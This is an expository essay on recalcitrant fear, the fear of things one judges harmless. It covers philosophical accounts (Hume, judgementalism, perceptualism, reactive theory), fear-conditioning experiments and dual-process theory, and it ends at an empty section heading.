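# When Fear Outlasts the Judgement That There Is No Danger

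## What it means to fear something you judge to be harmless

People are sometimes afraid of things they know cannot hurt them. A woman finds a house spider on her living-room wall. She knows it is harmless and would say so if asked, but she still cannot go near it. Her heart pounds, she stays by the door, and she asks a neighbour to carry the spider out. Philosophers call an emotion like hers recalcitrant because it persists despite her conflicting judgement. They have argued for decades over what such cases show about the nature of emotion. Psychologists have studied the same conflict in experiments on how people learn and lose fears, and clinicians see it in patients who agree that a fear is exaggerated but still have it.

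Healthy people can also fear something they judge to be harmless. At the Grand Canyon in Arizona, visitors can walk out over the gorge on a glass floor. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *At Grand Canyon skywalk, controversial twist on eco-tourism*, most look hesitant where the glass begins and many admit to vertigo in their first steps, though some are soon jumping up and down. The operator's page, Grand Canyon West's *Grand Canyon Skywalk Glass Bridge*, gives a total of over 10 million visitors, few of whom would presumably have stepped onto the glass if they had expected it to break.

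The puzzle is also old. In his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739, book 1, part 3, section 13), the Scottish philosopher David Hume describes a man in an iron cage that hangs from a high tower. The man trembles when he looks down, though he "knows himself to be perfectly secure from falling" because he has experience of how solid iron is.

Hume explains the fear by habit. The man has learned from experience to connect a great drop with falling, and falling with death. In those past cases, depth usually came with a lack of support. Only the lack of support makes things fall, but the depth is more striking and has accompanied falling so often that the sight of it alone makes him imagine falling. This vivid idea brings on fear, which makes the idea more vivid and so increases the fear.

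This was awkward for Hume's theory. He held that all reasoning about causes is an effect of habit on the imagination, which implies that judgement and imagination should never disagree. He answered that habit produces two kinds of general rule. A crude rule links depth with falling. A more careful rule, formed by reflecting on which circumstances matter, separates the cause from whatever merely accompanies it, and by that rule the man in the cage is safe. People attribute the careful rule to their judgement and the crude one to their imagination, though both come from habit. Modern theorists still disagree about whether fear and judgement come from one mechanism or two.

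### Recalcitrant fear and its lookalikes

Most philosophers now use a definition of recalcitrant emotion from D'Arms and Jacobson (2003), in *The significance of recalcitrant emotion (or, anti-quasijudgmentalism)*. They call an emotion recalcitrant when it continues "despite the agent's making a judgement that is in tension with it". A person with recalcitrant fear is "afraid of something despite believing that it poses little or no danger". The judgement here is explicit: it is what the person sincerely concludes and would state if asked.

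Several other states look much the same from outside, including plain ignorance. A woman who thinks a house spider's bite could kill her is wrong about spiders, but her fear fits her belief, and the obvious remedy is to tell her the facts.

Doubt is harder to rule out. Someone may think that the spider is probably harmless without being sure that it is a house spider. One visitor to the glass walkway told The Christian Science Monitor that you know you are safe once you have stepped out and the floor feels like any other floor, which suggests that he may have been less certain before that. What people do besides avoiding the thing can help to show whether they have such doubts. D'Arms and Jacobson observe that a phobic's behaviour looks much less like an ordinary frightened person's when all of it is considered. If the woman thought the spider was dangerous, she would hardly let her neighbour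 pick it up without a warning.

A person may also have good reason to fear a small chance of a great harm. She can agree that a cable will almost certainly hold and still think that a thousand-metre fall is worth fearing. D'Arms and Jacobson distinguish risk, which an actuary could measure (the odds of dying on a plane trip compared with a car trip, for example), from whether a thing is worth fearing. Accepting that the risk is low does not settle whether the thing is worth fearing. The fear becomes recalcitrant only if she also concludes that there is little or nothing to be afraid of. The word "little" in the definition leaves this boundary vague. The house spider is a useful example because there is no great harm, however unlikely, to justify the fear.

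A fear is recalcitrant only if it persists despite the conflicting judgement. In *Navigating Recalcitrant Emotions*, Grzankowski imagines someone who takes fright at a brightly coloured snake, then recognises it as a harmless species that mimics a venomous one. If she calms down, her fear conflicted with her judgement only for a moment, so it was not recalcitrant. He adds that this momentary conflict already raises most of the philosophical problem, whether or not the fear persists.

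A fear that arises without any judgement behind it is not necessarily recalcitrant, because, as Majeed points out in *What Not to Make of Recalcitrant Emotions*, it need not contradict anything the person thinks. He also allows that a recalcitrant fear may rest on a judgement, perhaps an unconscious one, that opposes the conscious judgement. If recalcitrant fear is defined by conflict, it can occur with or without a hidden judgement, which is partly why explanations of it can differ so widely. Benbaji (2013), in *How is recalcitrant emotion possible?*, illustrates the difficulty with Jane, who was bitten by a dog in childhood and now fears a puppy that she knows is in no way dangerous. If she really believes the puppy is harmless, it is not obvious what she is afraid of.

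### The parts of fear

Perhaps only part of a fear conflicts with the judgement that there is no danger. In the 1960s the psychologist Peter Lang noticed that what people said about their fear often matched poorly with what they did and how their bodies reacted. He came to treat fear as three loosely connected sets of responses: verbal reports, overt behaviour such as avoidance, and bodily changes such as a faster heartbeat (Taschereau-Dumouchel, Michel and colleagues, 2022, *Putting the “mental” back in “mental disorders”*).

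Verbal reports can be divided further, because a researcher can ask how afraid a person feels or how likely she thinks it is that something bad will happen, and the answers may differ. Fear then has four parts: the feeling, the bodily arousal, the urge to flee or keep away, and the stated expectation of harm. In the woman with the spider, only the stated expectation agrees with her judgement.

Felt fear, bodily reactions and avoidance can also fail to match in other ways. Taschereau-Dumouchel and colleagues report that some patients describe intense fear while their heart rate and sweating stay normal or even low, and that others show the opposite pattern. Beta-blockers, drugs that slow the heart, can reduce pounding and trembling without necessarily reducing anxiety. People who successfully avoid what they fear tend to report less fear over time, yet the avoidance can continue for a long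 time. In the phobia experiments that the *Systematic Review of Studies on Subliminal Exposure to Phobic Stimuli* collects, avoidance and reported fear were often unrelated, so a person might come closer to the feared thing and feel just as afraid. The three seem to match more closely when the emotion is intense.

Even the highest estimates that Taschereau-Dumouchel and colleagues cite put the variance self-report shares with the other measures at about 27 to 28 per cent. *Multivoxel pattern analysis reveals dissociations between subjective fear and its physiological correlates* reports a correlation of 0.43 between people's fear ratings and their skin responses, each averaged by animal category. Squaring that figure gives a shared variance of a little under a fifth.

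Researchers disagree about how to interpret the mismatch. Self-report may be a noisy measure of a single underlying state. Taschereau-Dumouchel and colleagues think instead that the feeling and the bodily defences have separate sources, and would keep the word "fear" for the feeling. *Understanding clinical fear and anxiety through the lens of human fear conditioning* (Beckers, Hermans and colleagues, 2023) uses the word for the whole set of reactions to danger. The broader usage suits the spider case better, because the puzzle there is why some of the woman's reactions match her judgement and others do not.

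### Learning and measuring fear in the laboratory

Much of the experimental evidence comes from fear conditioning, in which a person learns to fear a neutral signal because something unpleasant follows it. Mertens, Boddez and colleagues describe the usual version in *A review on the effects of verbal instructions in human fear conditioning*. The experimenter shows a blue square followed by a mild electric shock, and a yellow square that is never followed by one. After some repetitions, the blue square alone sets off a stronger reaction than the yellow one. Researchers measure learned fear as the difference between the two reactions, because this leaves out the response the person would have to any square on a screen. If the experimenter then keeps showing the blue square without shocks, the reaction declines, which psychologists call extinction.

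The skin conductance response, one of three measures that recur in these experiments, is a brief rise in sweating that begins one to four seconds after the signal appears and is detected by electrodes on the palm. It reflects arousal in general. Lonsdorf, Menz and colleagues (2017) warn in their methods guide, *Don’t fear ‘fear conditioning’*, that any new or striking event can produce one. The response also fades with repetition, so a drop during extinction may mean only that the participant has got used to the signal.

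The startle response is the reflex blink to a sudden noise, typically a burst of static that lasts a twentieth of a second. Electrodes near the eye record how strongly the eyelid muscle contracts, and people blink harder during a signal they have learned to fear. For expectancy ratings, participants state how likely they think a shock is, often each time a signal appears. Of these measures, the ratings are closest to the woman's statement that the spider will not hurt her. But asking for ratings may draw attention to the link between signal and shock, and so create some of the knowledge they are meant to measure.

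An experimenter who measures only sweating may conclude that fear follows stated belief, when measuring blinking would have suggested otherwise. Lonsdorf and colleagues report that skin conductance, which rises with sweating, differs between the shock signal and the safe one almost exclusively in people who can say which is which. The startle response, measured by blinking, seems to differ even without that knowledge, although some studies have not found this.

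*Measuring fear* (Constantinou, Purves and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment that uses the procedure and comes close to deliberately producing a recalcitrant fear. Seventy-three young adults saw a small and a large orange circle. For each person, a shock followed one of the circles on nine of its twelve showings and never followed the other. Participants rated their expectation of a shock from 1 (certain of no shock) to 9 (certain of a shock), and by the last showings their ratings for the two circles differed by 6.59 points on average. After a ten-minute break, they saw each circle 24 more times without shocks. Over the final eight showings, the difference in expectation was only 0.14 points, and the difference in skin conductance had also disappeared.

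The participants then rated how unpleasant, frightening and arousing they found each circle, again on nine-point scales. Their ratings of the two circles did not differ before the experiment, but now the circle that had once come with shocks scored 2.99 points worse, even though they no longer expected a shock from it.

The result needs careful interpretation, partly because the ratings mix dislike with fear. The researchers also did not collect ratings straight after the shocks, so nobody can tell how far the bad feeling had already faded. People who were slower to stop expecting a shock also tended to feel worse about the circle afterwards (a correlation of 0.35), so feeling and expectation were not wholly independent.

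### Anxiety disorders

In an anxiety disorder, fear or worry is out of proportion to the actual threat, persists, and interferes with ordinary life. If the woman's fear of spiders met this description, a clinician might diagnose a specific phobia, a persistent fear of one kind of object or situation, such as heights or flying. People with panic disorder have repeated, unexpected attacks of intense fear, with a pounding heart and shortness of breath, and dread the next attack or what it might do to them. People with social anxiety disorder fear other people's scrutiny and bad opinion. People with generalised anxiety disorder worry excessively about many things, on most days for months, and find the worry hard to control.

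Obsessive-compulsive disorder involves intrusive thoughts (that one's hands are contaminated, for instance) and repeated acts, such as washing or checking, done to relieve the distress. The American Psychiatric Association moved it from the anxiety disorders to a chapter of its own in the 2013 edition of its diagnostic manual.

Not every fear in these disorders is recalcitrant. Much of the worry is about things that really are uncertain, such as a child's health or a job. Even fear of flying, a textbook case, may not be recalcitrant. D'Arms and Jacobson note that someone who dreads flying may be afraid of having a panic attack on the plane, and she may be right to expect one. That fear is consistent with the judgement that flying is safe.

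Conditioning is a partial model of how such disorders begin. Beckers and colleagues point out that many patients recall no frightening event that could have started the disorder, and that people also learn fears by watching others or hearing about danger. Patients mostly learn to fear a shock signal about as readily as anyone else, but in many studies they react more strongly than other people to the safe signal.

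### Four points of dispute

The main explanations of recalcitrant fear give different answers to four questions.

- Do frightened people really disbelieve in the danger? The woman may be perfectly sincere and still hold, in some form, that the spider could hurt her. Psychiatrists once required adults with a phobia to recognise that their fear was excessive, and have since dropped the requirement.
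- Does being told that one is safe remove the fear? If fear rests on the expectation of harm, then news that the person believes ought to end it, and experimenters can test this by announcing that there will be no more shocks.
- Why does reasoning so often fail in anxiety disorders, and what works instead?
- Is it irrational to have such a fear? Many philosophers think that something has gone wrong in a person who fears what she judges harmless, although they do not agree on what it is.

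## Fear as a judgement and fear as a perception

Whether the woman with the spider contradicts herself depends on what fear is. If fearing the spider includes judging it dangerous, she judges it both dangerous and not dangerous. If fear is more like seeing, she may be no more confused than someone who sees a straight stick as bent when it is half under water.

### Fear as a judgement

Judgementalism, often called cognitivism, is the view that an emotion is, or at least contains, an evaluative judgement such as "this is dangerous". Its best-known modern defenders are the philosophers Robert Solomon and Martha Nussbaum. Both argued against the idea that an emotion is a bodily disturbance accompanied by a feeling and involves little thought.

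Nussbaum opens *Emotions as Judgments of Value and Importance* with the death of her mother, who fell gravely ill in a Philadelphia hospital while Nussbaum was lecturing in Dublin. She felt at the mercy of forces she could not control, and she admits that this fits the picture of emotions as something like gusts of wind. But unlike a gust of wind, which is not about the things it strikes, her fear was about her mother, and without that object it would have been mere trembling.

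Her fear also depended on beliefs. Following Aristotle, she holds that a frightened person must believe that something bad is coming, that it is serious, that she cannot ward it off, and that the outcome is still open. When such a belief changes, the emotion usually changes too. Better news from the hospital would have turned her fear into relief. On the flight home she was angry with the flight attendants for smiling, but the anger soon passed when she reflected that they meant no offence. Pendoley (2023), in *Stubborn emotions, stubborn beliefs*, takes a similar example from Solomon, in which a man who is angry with someone for stealing his car will often calm down once he learns that nobody stole it.

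Judgementalism also explains how a fear can be mistaken, since a judgement can be false. A bodily reaction such as a pounding heart would not explain this on its own, because it cannot be right or wrong about spiders.

All this would still be true if beliefs merely caused emotions. To show that an emotion is a judgement, Nussbaum borrows an account of judging from the Stoics, a school of ancient Greek philosophers. Something appears to a person to be so, and she accepts the appearance, rejects it or leaves the matter open. The sun looks about a foot wide, for example, but an adult who knows some astronomy rejects that appearance. On this account, Nussbaum grieved by accepting that a person central to her life was gone. Fully accepting this was already the upheaval, so she did not accept it coolly first and then start to grieve. She thinks no bodily change had to come with it. If her pulse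 had never gone above sixty, nobody would have had reason to conclude that she was not grieving.

This account has trouble explaining the woman's fear of the spider. She seems to reject the spider's dangerous look just as the adult rejects the look of the sun, and someone who has rejected an appearance should have no emotion that consists in accepting it. Nussbaum mentions in a note that Aristotle and the Roman Stoic Seneca allowed for a milder reaction, in which an appearance that a person has not accepted startles her before she is really afraid. That could explain why the woman jumps when she first sees the spider, but not why she is still standing at the door ten minutes later.

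### Two judgements about one spider

Judgementalists therefore have to say that the woman judges the spider to be dangerous and also judges it to be harmless. They have tried to make this sound less strange.

One way is to loosen what counts as a judgement. Solomon, in *Emotions, Thoughts, and Feelings*, complains that readers took his slogan, "Emotions are judgments", to mean detached verdicts that a person could put into words. He points out that animals judge whether something is worth eating or chasing, and that people constantly judge the position and movement of their own bodies without thinking about it. He eventually wrote of "judgments of the body", which people experience as feelings. Such a judgement could easily persist despite the woman's stated opinion. But the more freely Solomon uses the word, the less his view differs from its main rival. A wordless evaluation that comes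 with the sight of the spider and does not change with her considered opinion sounds a lot like a perception. Solomon agreed that perception captures the immediate kind of emotional reaction well.

Nussbaum keeps a stricter idea of judgement and suggests that people do not always take in what they say. She thinks that someone who calmly announces that her mother is dead and that she is not at all disturbed is in denial, saying the words without fully accepting them. In the same way, the woman might know the textbook fact about house spiders without having fully accepted it.

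Nussbaum has also proposed, as Pendoley reports, that people with recalcitrant emotions switch between incompatible judgements and never hold both at once. *What if Kant Had Had a Cognitive Theory of the Emotions?* describes such a person as changing from moment to moment, rather than as divided into parts that fight for control. This account fits people who waver, such as a nervous flyer whose confidence comes and goes. But the woman with the spider can say that it is harmless while she is trembling, so she would have to switch between judgements too fast to notice.

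In clinical psychology, the view closest to judgementalism is that of Aaron Beck, the American psychiatrist who founded cognitive therapy. Beck held that anxiety rests on a belief about threat, and that an anxious person overestimates how likely or how bad some harm is and underestimates her ability to cope with it. He knew that phobic patients often say there is no danger. He explained this by saying that they have two sets of beliefs, one for when they are far from the feared thing and another that takes over as they get near it. A man who is afraid of flying may put the chance of a crash at almost zero when he is at home but think a crash quite likely by the time the plane takes off.

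Beck's claim is more modest than Nussbaum's, since a belief can produce anxiety without being part of it. It is also easier to check, because a researcher can ask frightened people to estimate the danger while they are close to what they fear.

### The charge of contradiction

The standard objection to judgementalism goes back to the American philosopher Patricia Greenspan, who published it in 1981. Grzankowski (2016), in *The Real Trouble with Recalcitrant Emotions*, sets it out in steps, using her example of Pat, a woman who is afraid of a lovable, toothless dog named Fido. The steps, slightly shortened, are as follows.

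1. Pat is rational.
2. Pat believes that Fido is not dangerous.
3. Pat is afraid of Fido.
4. Anyone who is afraid of Fido believes that he is dangerous (this is judgementalism).
5. So Pat believes that Fido is dangerous and also believes that he is not.
6. Nobody who believes something and also believes its opposite is rational.
7. So Pat is not rational, which contradicts step 1.

At least one of these steps must be rejected, and most philosophers reject step 4. Grzankowski points out that step 6 is also doubtful. A reader who does not know that Mark Twain was Samuel Clemens may believe that Twain wrote novels and deny that Clemens did. He believes something and its opposite but is still rational, because he thinks of the man in two different ways.

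An opponent of judgementalism can answer that Pat is not like this reader. She knows there is only one dog, and she seems to think of him in the same way when she fears him and when she calls him harmless. Benbaji, whom Grzankowski quotes, adds that we cannot assign the fear and the belief to separate compartments of Pat's mind when both are active and she is aware that they conflict.

Grzankowski replies on the judgementalists' behalf that Pat has only introspection to show that she is thinking of Fido in a single way, and introspection misses things such as repressed beliefs and prejudices that people sincerely deny. He also uses a thought experiment in which Oscar sees the singer Pavarotti swimming in a hotel pool. That night, without Oscar's knowledge, someone moves him to a planet that looks just like Earth, where an exact double of Pavarotti performs. Years later Oscar watches the double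 on stage, remembers the pool, and thinks that Pavarotti swims and sings. He has combined thoughts about two different men, and he could not discover this by introspection.

This saves judgementalism from contradiction, but Grzankowski thinks the consequence is unacceptable. Recalcitrant emotions are common, so judgementalists would have to say that people are very often unable to tell what they think. Whenever the woman said she saw no danger in the spider, she would be unaware of her own judgement that it was dangerous.

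Pendoley defends judgementalism by arguing that ordinary beliefs can be as stubborn as fears. She describes an experiment by Johnson and Seifert (1994) in which people read invented news reports about a warehouse fire. According to one report, there were cans of oil paint and gas cylinders in the room where the fire started, and the experimenters later corrected this. More than nine in ten participants remembered the correction and said they accepted it, but nine in ten still relied on the paint and gas when they answered questions about the fire.

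Pendoley recognises that these readers may not have noticed the inconsistency, whereas the woman with the spider is aware of hers. Pendoley therefore turns to an experiment that Batson published in 1975. The participants read what they took to be a suppressed newspaper article about new proof that the New Testament's writers knew Jesus was not the son of God. Some religious believers accepted the article as true and then reported believing more strongly than before that Jesus was the son of God. That comes closer to the spider case, but some later researchers have failed to find this kind of backfire and others have found it only in special conditions. Better-established findings, such as people's habit of rating evidence more highly when it agrees with them, show that beliefs resist evidence, but not that a lucid person will knowingly hold two opposite beliefs about a spider in front of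 her.

Pendoley also doubts that conflicting beliefs are always irrational. A careful author can believe each sentence of a long book and also believe that it must contain a mistake somewhere. But the author's doubt comes from adding up many small chances of error, while the woman has only one claim to consider and no doubt about it.

Milona (2021), in *The Attitudinalist Challenge to Perceptualism about Emotion*, observes that people who fear what they judge harmless do not feel that they are making contradictory judgements, and he thinks this is a major reason many philosophers have abandoned judgementalism. If the woman found that she believed both that her front door was locked and that it was unlocked, she would go and check, but she has nothing to check about the spider.

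### Fear as a perception

Milona defines perceptualism as the view that emotional experiences essentially involve "non-doxastic, affective representations of value". On this view, to fear a spider is to have a feeling in which the spider seems dangerous, and it can seem dangerous even to someone who does not believe it is. He quotes the philosopher Sabine Döring, who compares emotion with sight. The harsh punishment of a toddler seems unjust to someone who is indignant at it, just as a cat seems to be on a mat to someone looking at it there.

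Perceptualists usually illustrate recalcitrant emotion with the Müller-Lyer illusion, a drawing of two lines of equal length, one ending in arrowheads and the other in fins that open outwards. The line with the open fins looks longer, even to someone who has measured both. In the same way, the spider still seems dangerous to the woman after she has concluded that it is harmless.

Christine Tappolet, one of the main defenders of the view that fear is a perception, bases it on similarities between emotion and sight. People cannot decide to be afraid any more than they can decide to see snow as red. Things in the surroundings normally cause both states, and both can be accurate or inaccurate. Animals and newborn babies also feel fear, although they presumably lack the concepts that a judgement requires. Tappolet rejects the compromise on which a frightened person merely thinks of a spider as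 dangerous without believing it, because imagining that a kitten is a tiger does not make anyone run away from it.

The American philosopher Jesse Prinz holds that fear is a perception of changes in one's own body, such as a racing heart. On this view, fear represents danger because those changes have the function of tracking danger. Prinz accepts that beliefs can influence emotions, but he thinks that when the senses conflict with what a person thinks, the senses usually have more influence.

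Döring calls the spider case "conflict without contradiction". Laasik (2020), in *Recalcitrant Emotions*, explains that the conflict is real because the fear and the judgement represent the world in incompatible ways, as a headache and a judgement could not. But the woman does not contradict herself, because she can keep both the fear and the judgement without being irrational.

Döring gives two reasons for this. Beliefs support conclusions, and a person who finds that two of her beliefs clash has to give one up. Perceptions do not work that way. Someone who sees that a thing is red and sees that it is round cannot infer a further perception of it as red and round. Döring thinks that emotions play no part in inference either. She also argues that to believe something is to regard it as true, whereas by default people merely trust what they see and feel. They treat sight and emotion as reliable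 but fallible sources of information, and can withdraw their trust in a particular case even though the impression remains.

Julien Deonna and Fabrice Teroni agree with perceptualists that emotions are experiences of value, but deny that fear has danger as part of its content. They say that fear of a dog is the experience of one's body getting ready to flee, freeze or fight, and that it is correct only if the dog is dangerous. On both accounts, the woman's fear of the spider is incorrect, but she has not contradicted herself.

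### Where the comparison with sight strains

It makes sense to ask someone why she is afraid of a dog, and she can sensibly answer "because it bites", but it would be odd to ask for her reason for seeing one line as longer than another. Milona is willing to say that everyday talk is slightly inaccurate and that, strictly speaking, nobody has reasons for an emotion. People have reasons for the choices and beliefs that affect their emotions, such as the belief that the dog bites. He concedes that this may count slightly against perceptualism. Tappolet holds that people do have reasons for their emotions. Sharp teeth and a short temper tend to make a dog dangerous, so anyone who notices them has some reason to perceive the dog as dangerous. Her reply works less well for the spider, because the woman may point to its long legs and the way it runs, but she does not think that these make it dangerous.

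Fear also depends on other mental states. The woman has to see the spider, remember it, or believe that it is behind the sofa before she can be afraid of it. And no organ detects danger the way the eye detects light. Tappolet answers that the lack of an organ shows only that emotion is not a form of sensory perception.

The influence of belief on fear is harder for perceptualism to explain. A student who thinks she has failed an important exam goes from fear to relief when she learns that she has passed, but the Müller-Lyer lines still look unequal to someone who learns that they are the same length. Pendoley concludes that a few stubborn fears cannot show that emotions in general are unaffected by belief. Prinz's version of perceptualism probably explains this influence best. The student's fear depends only on her beliefs about the exam, whereas the woman also sees the spider, which can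 keep her afraid despite her judgement that there is no danger.

Perceptualists have the most trouble with attention. Michael Brady argues that fear captures a person's attention and keeps it, so that she goes on looking for signs of a danger she has already decided is not there. He thinks this is part of what makes such a fear irrational, and he and Bennett Helm both object that an illusion is not irrational. Tappolet replies that a stick that looks bent in water may also hold someone's attention. She adds that not all emotions hold attention, since a bored person's attention wanders and a disgusted person tends to look away. These are good reasons not to define emotion by its hold on attention, but Brady still seems right about fear, because the woman keeps watching the spider while few people feel any need to keep watching the two lines of the illusion.

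Laasik defends the comparison by arguing that the Müller-Lyer lines are a poor example of how sight works. He draws on Edmund Husserl, the German philosopher who founded phenomenology, the study of experience as people live through it. Someone who looks at an object expects it to look a certain way from other sides and in other light, and looking further either confirms those expectations or shows they were wrong. A thing that looks green in poor light may look red in better light. For a while the observer has evidence for both colours without contradicting herself.

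Laasik thinks fear involves similar expectations. A man who fears his neighbour's Rottweiler expects the fear to grow as the dog comes up to him, and if he finds himself smiling instead, his own experience counts against the fear. Most illusions and fears can be corrected in this way. The Müller-Lyer illusion is an exception because no amount of looking corrects it.

Laasik himself raises a difficulty for this view, which is that frightened people mostly want to get away and so never collect the evidence. He answers that they can still seek it out. The ski jumper Walter Steiner had a terrible fall during a competition and insisted on jumping again, because he knew that otherwise he might never master his fear.

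### Bad reasons and earlier warnings

Benbaji argues in *How is recalcitrant emotion possible?* that no theory reducing emotion to judgement, desire or a mixture of the two can allow for irrational emotion without making it a contradiction. Desire does seem a poor candidate. The woman does not want to be bitten, but neither does the neighbour who calmly picks up the spider, so this desire alone cannot be her fear. If the theorist adds a belief that the spider might bite, that belief contradicts her judgement that there is no danger.

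Benbaji thinks the comparison with illusions is misleading too, and prefers a comparison with akrasia, or acting against one's better judgement. A smoker who has decided to stop and then lights a cigarette acts for a reason, the pleasure of smoking, but it is a worse reason than the ones he had for stopping. A recalcitrant fear is likewise a response to worse reasons. On this view the person is irrational but not inconsistent, which is how many people see her. In the spider case, however, it is not obvious what the worse reason is if the woman sees nothing about the spider that suggests danger.

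Kevin Mulligan, Jean Moritz Müller and Olivier Massin have defended a different account, the reactive theory, which Díaz and Tappolet set out and criticise in *Reasons for Fear*. On this theory, a person first represents something as dangerous, without emotion, and is then afraid of it for that reason, so fear is not what makes her aware of the danger. Someone who sees a tiger leaping at her takes it to be dangerous and responds with fear. The theory is meant to cover every case of fear, so a state without the earlier grasp of danger, or with some other reason behind it, would not be fear.

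On this view, the woman must have represented the spider as dangerous before she feared it, although she judges that it is not. The puzzle is now about that earlier state, and reactive theorists disagree about what it is. Massin allows it to be imagination as well as perception or belief, so vividly imagining the spider running up her arm might be enough, much as Hume's man in the cage is afraid because he imagines falling.

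Díaz and Tappolet accept that people sometimes recognise a danger first and become afraid afterwards, but deny that it must always happen in that order. They say that believing a tiger is about to attack can be reason enough for fear, and that this belief contains no evaluation. A reactive theorist could reply that calling something an attack already involves seeing it as a threat.

Much of the dispute concerns language. Müller thinks it significant that people speak of emotions as directed "towards" or "at" things, but of perceptions as being "of" them. Díaz and Tappolet point out that English speakers are afraid *of* tigers. They also searched more than a billion words of contemporary American English and found no phrases such as "fear directed towards". This weakens the linguistic argument for the reactive theory, although word counts cannot settle whether people recognise danger before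 they feel fear.

### Telling danger from offence

Díaz and Prinz (2023), in *The role of emotional awareness in evaluative judgment*, cite studies in which making people afraid affected their judgements of danger. That would be surprising if fear always came after the recognition of danger and added nothing to it.

They studied alexithymia, a difficulty in identifying and describing emotions. They reasoned that if judgements of danger draw on fear, and judgements of offensiveness on anger, then people who confuse fear with anger should also have trouble telling what is dangerous from what is offensive. In the first study, 148 people looked at twelve pictures, including a snake, a violent scene, a dirty fridge and a car accident. One group rated how afraid, angry, disgusted and sad each picture made them. The other rated how dangerous, offensive and foul its contents were, and how far they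 amounted to an irrevocable loss. People with higher alexithymia scores drew weaker distinctions in both groups, with a correlation of −0.42 in each.

In a second study, 296 people gave only the evaluations, and the correlation was much weaker, at −0.16. Two parts of the alexithymia score, difficulty identifying feelings and a tendency to avoid thinking about them, still predicted weaker distinctions after Díaz and Prinz allowed for inattention and skill at reasoning puzzles. All the measures together explained about 8 per cent of the differences between people.

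These results fit both perceptualism and judgementalism, since on both views being afraid involves evaluating something as dangerous. They are harder to reconcile with the view that people work out what is dangerous from plain facts, with no help from emotion. Another possible explanation is that people who give much the same answer to every question will separate the evaluations poorly and may also score fairly high on the alexithymia questionnaire. Nobody in either study rated both their own fear and the danger in the same picture, so the results cannot show how often people fear something they judge to be harmless, as with the spider.

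### Bets, reassurance and argument

Suppose someone offers the woman a bet on whether the spider will hurt her neighbour when he picks it up. A perceptualist expects her to bet as confidently as he would, just as people who have measured the Müller-Lyer lines would bet that they are equal. If she also believes the spider is dangerous, that belief ought to affect the odds she accepts. On Beck's view, she should become less willing to bet on the neighbour's safety as she gets closer to the spider. Judgementalists can avoid the test by saying that the frightening belief doesn't affect her decisions about money, but they would then have to explain why it still keeps her by the door.

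Reassurance is a less clear-cut test. If fear is a judgement of danger, it should end when the person believes the news that she is safe. If fear is like an illusion, she should believe the news and stay afraid. The student with the exam stops being afraid and the woman with the spider doesn't, so both sides need to explain when reassurance ends fear. Judgementalists can say that a second judgement sometimes survives the news, and if Nussbaum is right about toggling, the fear should then come and go. Perceptualists have to allow that news sometimes changes how a thing appears. For a reactive theorist, the outcome depends on whether the news changes the state that first represented the danger. The woman's belief may change at once while she goes on imagining the spider on her arm.

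According to *Upheavals of Thought*, Metapsychology's review of Nussbaum's book of the same name, her version of judgementalism does not imply that argument can cure a fear. A person does not lose a frightening belief merely by acquiring a contrary one, and she may find the frightening belief harder to identify because she already holds the sensible one. Beck helped patients put the frightening belief into words and then test it against what happens. Perceptualists expect argument alone to change fear of the spider as little as it changes how the two lines look, but Tappolet thinks emotional dispositions can change with learning and surroundings far more than ordinary sight can.

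Beck and Laasik would therefore both have reason to send the woman closer to the spider, but they would expect different results. If Beck is right, her estimate of the danger rises as she approaches, and her fear fades as she learns that the estimate was wrong. If Laasik is right, her fear can fade even though her opinion of the spider never changes.

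## A fast automatic system and a slow reasoning one

The woman at the living-room door says the spider is harmless while she trembles at it. Many psychologists think she has, roughly, reached two conclusions by different routes. According to dual-process theory, people answer questions in two ways, one fast and automatic, the other slow and deliberate, and the two can give different answers to the same question. On this view, the woman's fear is the fast answer, and reaching the opposite answer by thinking does not stop it.

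The psychologist Daniel Kahneman popularized the idea in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), where he calls the fast processes System 1 and the slow ones System 2. Most people see at a glance that a face is angry, but have to work out 17 times 24. Kahneman stressed that the two systems are convenient fictions and that neither has its own place in the brain. Other theorists take the division more literally, and some have tried to locate each system in the brain.

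### Two answers to one question

In *The Empirical Case for Two Systems of Reasoning*, the cognitive scientist Steven Sloman (1996) gives the most direct argument for two systems. He starts with a shopper working out her change, who sometimes finds that the answer springs to mind and sometimes has to do the arithmetic. He thinks the immediate answer comes from association, in which one idea calls up others that resemble it or have often come with it, while the arithmetic comes from following rules.

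He then looked for problems on which the two kinds of reasoning give conflicting answers. A problem meets his Criterion S if it makes people believe two contradictory answers at the same time. He uses "believe" loosely, for any "propensity, feeling, or conviction that a response is appropriate", even one too weak to act on. He assumes that a single system would settle on one answer to a question at a time. On that assumption, a person must have at least two systems if one answer stays compelling after she has accepted another that contradicts it.

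His best-known example is a problem that he and Amos Tversky published in 1983. Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. Participants judged whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. In some versions of the experiment, more than 80 per cent chose the feminist bank teller. But every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so that answer cannot be the more probable one. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould knew this and still found that "a little homunculus in my head continues to jump up and down", insisting that Linda couldn't be just a bank teller.

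Mugg (2013), in *Simultaneous Contradictory Belief and the Two-Systems Hypothesis*, objects that Sloman never shows that people hold both answers at once. They might give the wrong answer, hear the explanation and change their minds, or they might switch back and forth, as Nussbaum thinks people with recalcitrant emotions do. Sloman did ask five colleagues, who all said that the Linda problem felt like the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which the lines go on looking unequal even after people learn they are equal. They said it did not feel like an ambiguous drawing of a cube, which people see first one way and then the other. Mugg reasonably gives little weight to what five professional psychologists report about their own minds.

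Gigerenzer and Regier (1996), in *How Do We Tell an Association From a Rule*, argue that people can also end up with two answers because they read the question in two ways. Some 30 to 40 per cent of people seem to take "Linda is a bank teller" to mean that she is a bank teller and not a feminist. On that reading, choosing the feminist bank teller is not a mistake. People can also reach two answers because of unstated assumptions, or because two respectable formal methods give different results.

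These objections are less damaging in the spider case. The woman understands what "harmless" means, and she says it while her heart is pounding, so the judgement and the fear overlap in time. A critic can still ask whether her fear is an answer to a question at all. Mugg notes that Sloman later took the Müller-Lyer illusion to show only that perception and knowledge depend on separate systems, which doesn't prove that there are two systems of reasoning. If fear is like perception, the spider case shows at most that fear and judgement depend on separate systems.

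Mugg also suggests a test for a hidden second answer. If people who accept the right answer about Linda still have to suppress the wrong one, the effort should make them worse at a demanding task immediately afterwards. This test now looks less promising, because in 2016 Martin Hagger and colleagues tried to reproduce this kind of mental fatigue in 23 laboratories and found almost no effect.

### Betting on jellybeans

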